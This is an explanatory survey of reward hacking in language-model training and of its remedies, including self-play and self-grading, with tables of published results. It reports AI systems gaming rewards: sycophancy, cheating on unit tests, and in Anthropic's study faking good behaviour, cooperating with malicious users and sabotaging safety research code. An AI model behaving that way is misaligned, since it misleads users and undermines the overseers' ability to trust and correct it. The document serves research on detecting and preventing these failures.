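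OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones to memory and training data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called this explanation an early assessment and did not publish measurements of each change's effect.

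The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model with a small number of users and recorded their ratings, preferences and usage. This trial could easily miss sycophancy because it measured much the same approval as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial users liked it. Afterwards, the company began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems.

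### A reward for goblins

A smaller case shows how a reward model's error can end up in synthetic data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the rise in mentions of goblins and gremlins in its models' metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, making them nearly 80 times as common per response there as elsewhere.

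In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs containing creature words such as "goblin" and "gremlin" than to outputs from the same tasks without them. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI had also reused model outputs as example answers for later training, and many of the examples used for GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins or gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4.

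OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress those words.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, can also lead to more serious misbehaviour. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat. It also began to pretend to behave well and to cooperate with malicious users, and it tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of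 the time.

Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. It helped to prevent the cheating, use more varied safety training, or tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Models given this permission still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehaviour.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in smaller models. Training a model to exploit the reward on coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. Training a model to exploit a reward through sycophancy raised its rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%. These models were trained to look for exploits, so ordinary training may spread such habits less.

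The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model trained on shortcuts learns to treat satisfying the evaluator as a separate goal from doing the task. This would explain why a habit learned on unit tests can affect conversations, but it is still a hypothesis.

### Staying close to the starting model

Beigi and colleagues compared several remedies for sycophancy, length and cheating on code. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

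| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length in tokens | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| No remedy | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

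The KL penalty removed less than half of the added sycophancy and lowered helpfulness by about nine points. Singhal's team found a similar trade-off when they tripled the penalty. WebGPT answers shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but a judge preferred them to answers from ordinary training only 45% of the time.

A developer can instead stop training when quality peaks, but finding the peak usually requires human judgements. Distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 55% one with reasonable confidence takes about 780 comparisons for each version of the model. Checking ten versions would take 7,800, more than the 5,000 the tax developer started with.

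### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

A developer can train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. One uses the lowest score, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average:

$$\text{reward} = \text{mean score} - \lambda \times \text{variance of the scores}$$

Suppose three reward models give a clear tax answer scores of 2, 2 and 2, and an answer padded with statutes scores of 5, 1 and 0. Both sets average 2, but the variance of the second is 4.67. With λ at 0.1, the padded answer's reward falls to 1.53.

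Ensembling fails when the reward models share a mistake. If all three learned from experts whose preferred answers happened to cite many statutes, they might all give the padded answer a 4. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because policies still exploit features that every member overrates.

In the table above, an ensemble cut sycophancy by about 18 points but lowered helpfulness by 12. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), penalising disagreement among three smaller reward models gave lower win rates than using one larger model in all four summarisation tests, but higher win rates in both tests on general instructions. The three models were smaller to keep the total size comparable, which may have made each of them less accurate.

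AdvPO, a 2024 method, estimates uncertainty from a single reward model and its original training comparisons, then trains the policy on a pessimistic version of the score. In Ono's tests, it raised a one-billion-parameter summariser's win rate from 21% to 47% but lowered a slightly larger model's from 67% to 58%. Each training step also took about 50% longer.

### Penalties for a known bias

When developers know what a reward model overrates, they can penalise that feature directly, but this may only replace one problem with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a good reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. The model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its multiple-choice accuracy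 did not change. None of these changes occurred without the penalty.

Length, confidence and flattery are all loosely related to quality and to one another. If a developer removes the reward for one, the policy can still raise its score through the others. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality. The differences appear only in the answers of a policy optimised against the corrected reward. They therefore recommend optimising at least two different models against that reward and measuring several biases in the results. They examined 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show success.

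The form of the penalty matters too. When a penalty is subtracted from the reward, a policy can gain by writing short answers even if they are useless. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks with length instead:

$$\text{new reward} = \frac{\text{reward}}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here ℓ is the answer's length, ℓ̄ is the average length of the model's answers to that question, and α sets the strength of the rescaling. A useless answer with a reward of 0 still gets 0, however short it is. In a test with checkable rewards, a model given ordinary training averaged 5,788 tokens per answer on MATH500, a set of maths problems, and scored 87.2. A model trained with the rescaled reward averaged 2,405 tokens and scored 88.7.

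Fein and colleagues correct the reward model itself. They average its internal representations of wordy correct answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and remove the resulting direction before the final layer computes a score. This reduced biases towards length, confidence and the position of an answer without significantly lowering accuracy on *RewardBench 2*. Sycophancy was too complicated to capture with a single direction.

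Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. In the example about the 215-day limit, a penalty of 0.05 would return the rate of agreement to 30%. The developer would need a program that reliably detects such agreement during training, and the policy might learn to agree in ways the program misses. Shapira and colleagues derive the best penalty but do not test it in training.

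### Fresh labels and adversarial auditing

In Ono's summarisation tests, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current answers fell towards 50%, the level expected from guessing, as the policy moved away from the starting model. One remedy is to have people compare the current answers and retrain the reward model on those comparisons. Anthropic did this in 2022, updating its reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback.

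The experiments do not separately measure the benefit of fresh human labels. The closest comparison is the retrained reward model in Beigi's table, which learned from answers that a model had written to exploit it. Retraining cut sycophancy from 67.6% to 43.1% and cheating on code from 56.9% to 32.3%. But the reward model was retrained only once, and the policy could then learn to exploit new weaknesses. Fresh labels also reflect any preference the raters share, so they would not stop raters from rewarding answers that agree with their own mistakes.

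Beigi's main method has two stages. First, one model, the hacker, learns to write answers that the reward model overrates. A second, the auditor, learns to tell these exploits from good answers by looking at the reward model's internal representations. The hacker earns more when it escapes detection, so both improve. During ordinary training, the developer then uses

$$\text{new reward} = \text{reward} \times A^{\gamma}$$

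where *A* is the auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine, and γ controls how severely doubt reduces the reward.

The reward model gave genuine answers and exploits almost the same scores. In a test with 500 high-scoring answers of each kind, its scores averaged 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, while the auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 and 0.21. With γ at 2, an answer with the average estimate for genuine answers would keep 79% of its reward, and one with the average for exploits would keep 4%. In another sample of high-scoring answers to coding tasks, 303 were exploits and 2 were genuine.

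The auditor gave the best results in Beigi's table, but the comparison comes from the team that invented the method, and the largest models they tested had 8 billion parameters. The method also requires access to the reward model's internals. An auditor trained on either sycophancy or length detected the other fairly well, but was little better than chance at spotting cheating on code. The auditor also learns what a good answer looks like from existing preferences, so it may accept flaws that people consistently like.

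### Discounting scores that could easily flip

Ono and colleagues change how the policy learns from the reward model, but not the reward model itself. Their training method draws several answers to each question and calculates each answer's advantage, *A*, which is its score minus the average score. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error in the sign pushes the policy the wrong way.

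The reward model calculates each score as a weighted sum of numbers that represent the answer. Let *h* be the list of numbers for one answer and *h̄* the average list for the group. The smallest change in the weights that would reverse the sign of *A* is

$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert}$$

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the error it guards against. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two answers, with advantages of 0.6 and 0.1, each lie at a distance of 2 from the average. Dividing advantage by distance gives the first answer a Δ of 0.3, so it keeps two thirds of its advantage. The second has a Δ of 0.05, so its multiplier is −1 and the policy learns to avoid it. Among answers with the same advantage, those farthest from the average lose the most.

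SignCert-PO gave the best results in five of six tests, as judged by a gold model. Summaries from a one-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones 16% of the time before reinforcement learning, 21% after ordinary training and 60% after training with SignCert-PO. In a test on general instructions, ordinary training lowered another model's win rate from 38% to 27%, while SignCert-PO raised it to 49%. SignCert-PO added almost no computing time.

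Its best result also beat the peak that perfect early stopping would have found in ordinary training. But the method still needed a KL penalty, because quality collapsed when the penalty was very weak. It also gives little protection against confident errors. If the reward model strongly overrates answers with many statutes, their advantage is large, so they keep most of their weight.

### Larger models and better rewards

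Making the policy larger does not fix a bad reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models, which process images and text, to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse dangerous ones. One reward was based only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A model with 235 billion parameters then judged the results.

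| Parameters | Hacking, form-only reward | Hacking, reward with reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Reward hacking fell as model size increased. Yet with the form-only reward, 54.9% of the largest model's answers were worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning. The better reward reduced that share to 26.4% and improved the average answer, but 11.9% of answers still exploited the reward.

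Adding more checks did not always help. Hacking by the largest model rose to 14.1% when the researchers also rewarded answers for mentioning things in the picture, which they detected with keywords. The policy could earn this bonus by naming objects without using the image properly. In a separate chart-reading task, a capable model checked the visual evidence instead of keywords, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. These rewards came from programs and models rather than human comparisons, and another model judged the answers, so the rates for systems trained on human feedback may differ.

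### What the remedies cost in human judgements

KL penalties, ensembles, uncertainty penalties and SignCert-PO can all work with the comparisons a developer already has. SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model had learned from the smallest set tested, 116,000 pairs, and helped less as the set grew. But even these methods need some independent judgements to choose their settings. For every method, Ono's team chose the settings that gave the highest true quality, and in a real project people would usually have to judge that quality.

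Early stopping needs new judgements throughout training, and fresh labelling needs them whenever the policy changes substantially. Correcting a known bias takes few labels, but someone must first notice it and later check that another has not replaced it. An auditor can find exploits without people labelling each one, although Beigi's team checked its examples of good answers against known measures of quality.

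When raters share a bias, such as a misremembered 215-day limit, the developer needs judgements made with more care, and collecting more quick ones would not help.

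## Can models set their own tasks and grade their own answers?

In mathematics and programming, models can already set their own tasks and grade their own answers, because a program or a proof checker can determine which answers are right. Where no such check exists, a model that grades its own work has so far needed human labels to keep its grades accurate. On open-ended work, such as choosing between research proposals, models still have worse judgment than experts.

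### Rewards from a fixed check

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check, such as comparing a final answer with a known one or running unit tests. The best-known early example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero from January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* describes applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it to imitate example answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded each one for a correct result and for following the required format.

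Training lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and about 16 answers per question, so programs scored about 5.3 million answers without anyone marking them. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the team took the model's most common answer from many attempts at each question.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training the released model, R1, with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. To limit reward hacking, it used its learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

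Training depends on each answer's advantage, as in the experiments by Ono and colleagues, but DeepSeek also divides it by the standard deviation of the rewards. If *r*ᵢ is the reward of answer *i*, then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, only about 15% of groups of 16 contain a right answer. As the model improves, it learns less from the easy questions in a fixed set. Developers then need new problems of suitable difficulty, which are another kind of scarce data.

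### Rewarding problems of middling difficulty

In self-play, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model do both jobs, with the programming language Python as the check. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. A task about the home-office rules might use this program:

```
def claim(full_days):
    return min(full_days, 210) * 6
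```

The proposer writes the program and an input of 230 days, and Python calculates the output, 1,260 crowns. The solver may have to predict that output, find an input that produces 1,260, or reconstruct the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python can check all three kinds of answer, so the proposer doesn't need to solve its own problem.

The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

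$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the solver makes ten predictions of the output for 230 days. Three are 1,260, the correct answer, and seven are 1,380, which leaves out the limit. Then *s* is 0.3 and the proposer's reward is 0.7.

The formula gives its highest reward to a task that the solver gets right only once. But a task that hard often gets no right answers at all, which earns nothing. If *p* is the solver's true chance of success, the proposer's average reward over ten attempts is

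$$(1-p) - (1-p)^{10}$$

The second term removes the cases in which the solver never succeeds. The average reward peaks at 0.70, when the solver succeeds about 23% of the time. A task that the solver has a 5% chance of solving earns 0.35 on average, and one that it has a 50% chance of solving earns 0.50.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the outside check as well. Their solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If *p̂* is the share of answers that agree with it, the proposer earns

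$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The solver then trains only on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers agree. In the home-office example, the most common answer is 1,380, with seven votes. The proposer earns 0.6 before any penalty, the question passes the filter, and the solver learns the wrong answer.

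### Gains and plateaus

Absolute Zero raised the average coding and maths scores of models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Its best 7-billion-parameter model beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-written examples by 1.8 points on average. Although the tasks involved only code, the maths scores of two 7-billion-parameter models rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points.

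R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average on seven maths benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9. Training the same model on human-written problems with known answers raised the average to 50.6, and mixing the two kinds raised it to 51.0. For this model, self-written problems could almost replace a human problem set. But a third of the gain did not depend on rewarding the proposer, since problems from a proposer with no special training brought the model to 45.0. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, such problems gave two thirds of the gain. Two models derived from Llama improved by less than three points in total.

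The improvement also didn't last. The 4-billion-parameter model got better for three rounds, then its score fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, declined after the first round. As the questions became harder, the solver's most common answer was wrong more often. According to another model, Gemini, it was right 71% of the time in the first round, but only 49% in the third and 42% in the fourth.

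Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline, because the smallest model started to get worse when 71% of its labels were right, while the larger one was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect a form of model collapse. The decline was worse when a single model both wrote and solved the problems. That model peaked in the first round, when 63% of its labels were right.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested two safeguards separately: a gate, which controls which proposed tasks enter training, and the reward. A strict gate kept training stable under every reward they tried, even one given to the solver only for agreeing with itself. Without the gate, none of the rewards kept training stable. Giving the proposer access to the true answers could even speed up the collapse when the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, because the proposer then supplied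 clean tasks on which the solver quickly settled into consistent but wrong answers.

Several later systems rely on an outside program or document collection. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses an external search system to train search agents on questions they write themselves. It needs no human-written questions or answers, though humans may well have written the documents it searches. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses optimisation software to check mathematical planning problems, and limits how many stored problems can share the same type and size. *CompassPlay* (2026) keeps Python or a proof checker as the verifier but bases the proposer's reward on where a task moves the solver, instead of on difficulty alone.

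### Formal proof

A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. A model therefore gets no credit for a lucky guess at the final answer, and a developer can check as many proofs as it has compute for. People or models still have to state the theorems correctly. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) started with 5,000 problems that software had translated into Lean, mostly from human-written mathematics. They removed about a third of the problems because another model labelled them impossible to prove as translated.

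The researchers then studied why self-play stops working in long runs, even with a perfect check. Their proposer writes a simpler relative of each unsolved theorem, and the solver makes eight attempts at it. When the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty, it learned to write needlessly complicated theorems. Late in training, more than 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or". These were hard enough to earn a reward but did not help the solver with the original problems.

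The remedy was a third role, the guide, which scores each invented theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

where *R*_solve is one minus the solver's success rate, or zero for theorems that the solver never proves or proves more easily than most of the batch. Suppose the solver proves a convoluted theorem in two of eight attempts and a neat one in four. They earn 0.75 and 0.5 for difficulty. If the guide scores them 0.2 and 0.9, their final rewards are 0.15 and 0.45, so the proposer learns to write the neat one.

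To estimate where progress would stop, the team fitted a curve to the share of problems solved at least once after *C* attempts:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the share solved at the start and *A* is the ceiling. The other two constants set when and how quickly progress happens. The estimated ceiling was 7% higher with guided self-play than with reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had solved more of the problems than one with 671 billion parameters given four attempts at each. But the smaller model had trained on those same problems for all 200 rounds, so this is weak evidence about which model is better at new ones.

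The guide is a language model that judges quality, and it worked here partly because people supervised it. During a long trial run, the researchers read the invented theorems, noted their faults and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise those faults.

### Grading without a fixed check

Early attempts at self-grading had no outside check. In January 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta introduced self-rewarding language models. They had a Llama 2 model write several answers to each question and score them out of five, then used DPO to train it on pairs of its best and worst answers. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its answers had also more than doubled in length, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4's bias toward longer answers.

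SPIN, a method from the same month, trains a model to distinguish human answers from those of its previous version. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that this process provably converges to the distribution of the human data. The model can therefore match the human examples but not improve on them.

Moonshot AI combined self-grading with fixed checks in its 2025 model Kimi K2. For tasks such as creative writing, one copy of the model compared answers against written rubrics. Some rubrics covered general qualities such as clarity, and others forbade tricks such as opening with praise for the user. Moonshot also kept training this copy on tasks with verifiable results, hoping that accuracy on those would improve its other judgements. The company warned that the rubrics might favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous.

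DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, grades proofs written in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. Experts first scored proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed. DeepSeek trained a grader to write a critique and predict the score, with a reward of one minus the difference between its score and the experts'. The grader could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while citing errors that weren't there. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the errors in a critique were real and justified the score. Adding this check to the grader's reward raised the quality of its critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, by the second model's estimate, without reducing the accuracy of its scores.

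The model that writes the proofs must also grade them. Leaving out a requirement about format, its reward is

$$0.76 \times \text{proof score} + 0.24 \times \text{accuracy of self-assessment}$$

Suppose the grader gives a proof 0.5. If the writer rated it 1, a perfect score, its self-assessment was off by 0.5 and it earns 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. If it also rated the proof 0.5, it earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. Repairing the proof would earn 1, so the scoring rewards the writer for finding and fixing its own mistakes.

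As the proof-writing model improved, its proofs became harder to grade. DeepSeek generated many critiques of each new proof, used the second model to confirm the reported faults, and trained the grader on the results. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a great deal of compute to draft and check its proofs.

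All these systems start from models pretrained on human text. They differ in what else people provided:

| System | Source of the problems | Check on the answers | Human contribution after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Existing collections | Known answers and test cases | Questions with answers or tests |
| Absolute Zero | The model | Python | Prompts and the three kinds of task |
| R-Zero | The model | The solver's majority vote | Prompts and the filtering rules |
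| Guided self-play in Lean | The model, based on unsolved theorems | Lean | Original mathematics problems and revisions to the guide's instructions |
| Self-rewarding Llama 2 | A model | The model's own scores | 3,200 example answers and about 1,600 examples of grading based on human rankings |
| Kimi K2's self-critique | Mixed collections | The model's own comparisons | Preference data and rubrics |
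| DeepSeekMath-V2 | About 17,500 contest problems | A trained grader with a second model checking it | The problems, and expert scores for proofs and critiques |

More recent work tries to extend self-play to tasks without a fixed check. *G-Zero* (2026) applies it to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains a problem-setter, a solver and a judge together. Training in *J-Zero* relies on predefined preference pairs, although the paper describes its method as using "zero data".

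### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model to solve new problems or just makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. They often test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *q* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

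Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model would average 96%, and the trained one only 50%. Training has made the model more useful while reducing the range of problems it can solve.

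Yang Yue and colleagues reported in April 2025 that models trained with verifiable rewards did better on the first attempt, but that the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. Another result from that year also suggested that training was bringing out skills the models already had. Rulin Shao and colleagues gave a Qwen maths model rewards at random, and its score on a standard set of problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points when the rewards were accurate. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards, so gains measured only on Qwen models call for some caution.

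However, pass@*k* can overstate the original model's ability, because with hundreds of attempts the model may reach some right answers by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right, and on this measure the trained models keep their advantage. Researchers at NVIDIA also found that much longer training on varied tasks let a small model solve some problems that its starting model never solved.

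*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps explain the disagreement by using experiments on artificial tasks, where the researchers controlled everything the model had seen. Reinforcement learning produced new abilities, measured at 128 attempts per problem, only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were just beyond what the model could already do reliably. The model also needed some earlier exposure to the relevant material. A well-designed proposer aims for problems of that difficulty, whereas many of the problems in a fixed set will be too easy or too hard.

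The Lean experiments provide some of the better evidence that training can produce new abilities. Bailey and colleagues counted every problem solved at any point in training, and guided self-play also solved more problems than sampling many proofs from the untrained model. Lean checks the whole proof, so a lucky final answer doesn't count. The experiments also confirm that training can make a model's attempts less varied. Of the three forms of reinforcement learning they tested, the standard method of comparing answers within a group did worst because the solver's attempts became too alike. The best of the three trained only on correct proofs of problems that the solver proved no more than half the time.

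By November 2026, AI was also solving very hard open problems in mathematics "at a remarkable clip" (Hall and Myers, 2026, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*). The AI can't have copied these solutions from known proofs, but we can't tell from the solutions which stage of training made them possible.

### Judging research and other open-ended work

A checker can recognise a good proof by its correct form, but it can't recognise a good research proposal that way. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose overall scores differ by at least two points on a five-point scale and whose raters were strongly confident.

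The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

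A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might raise the scores of both.

These results also show that training a reward model for research judgement would be expensive. Unlike a Lean check, a research judgement depends on which expert makes it. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs. If each answer is equally likely, a verdict with 53% agreement carries about 0.003 bits of information about what another researcher would choose. The final 77% agreement still gives only 0.22 bits, and reaching it took confidence ratings, discussion and the removal of close cases.

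Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference would be a serious problem if models were trained on their own grades, because they would keep rewarding the habits they already have.

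Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He says the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would like. This is one commentator's impression, but we would expect it if training had relied too heavily on AI graders.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Verifiable rewards are a plausible cause, since they let developers train on millions of answers to checkable tasks but not to open-ended ones. However, no one has isolated their effect, and performance on open-ended tasks is also harder to measure.

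Other tests suggest that this divide also exists within research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. It compared each model with the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing for its experiments to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. But these problems came with a numerical score, so the models did not have to decide what was worth studying. Comparing only final scores, without regard to computing, showed steady improvement but no acceleration.

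Hall and Myers compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in *IdeaTaste*. They gave models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with research published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches.

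A proposal that matches no later paper could be a good idea that researchers overlooked. To check, Zhong and colleagues had experts judge proposals without knowing who wrote them. The experts considered the models' unmatched proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers. The two studies may disagree because designing a study for a question someone has already chosen is easier than finding an approach that will work in a new field.

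Open-ended performance can also improve quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models on Epoch's work tasks in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. In the November results, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although these two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.
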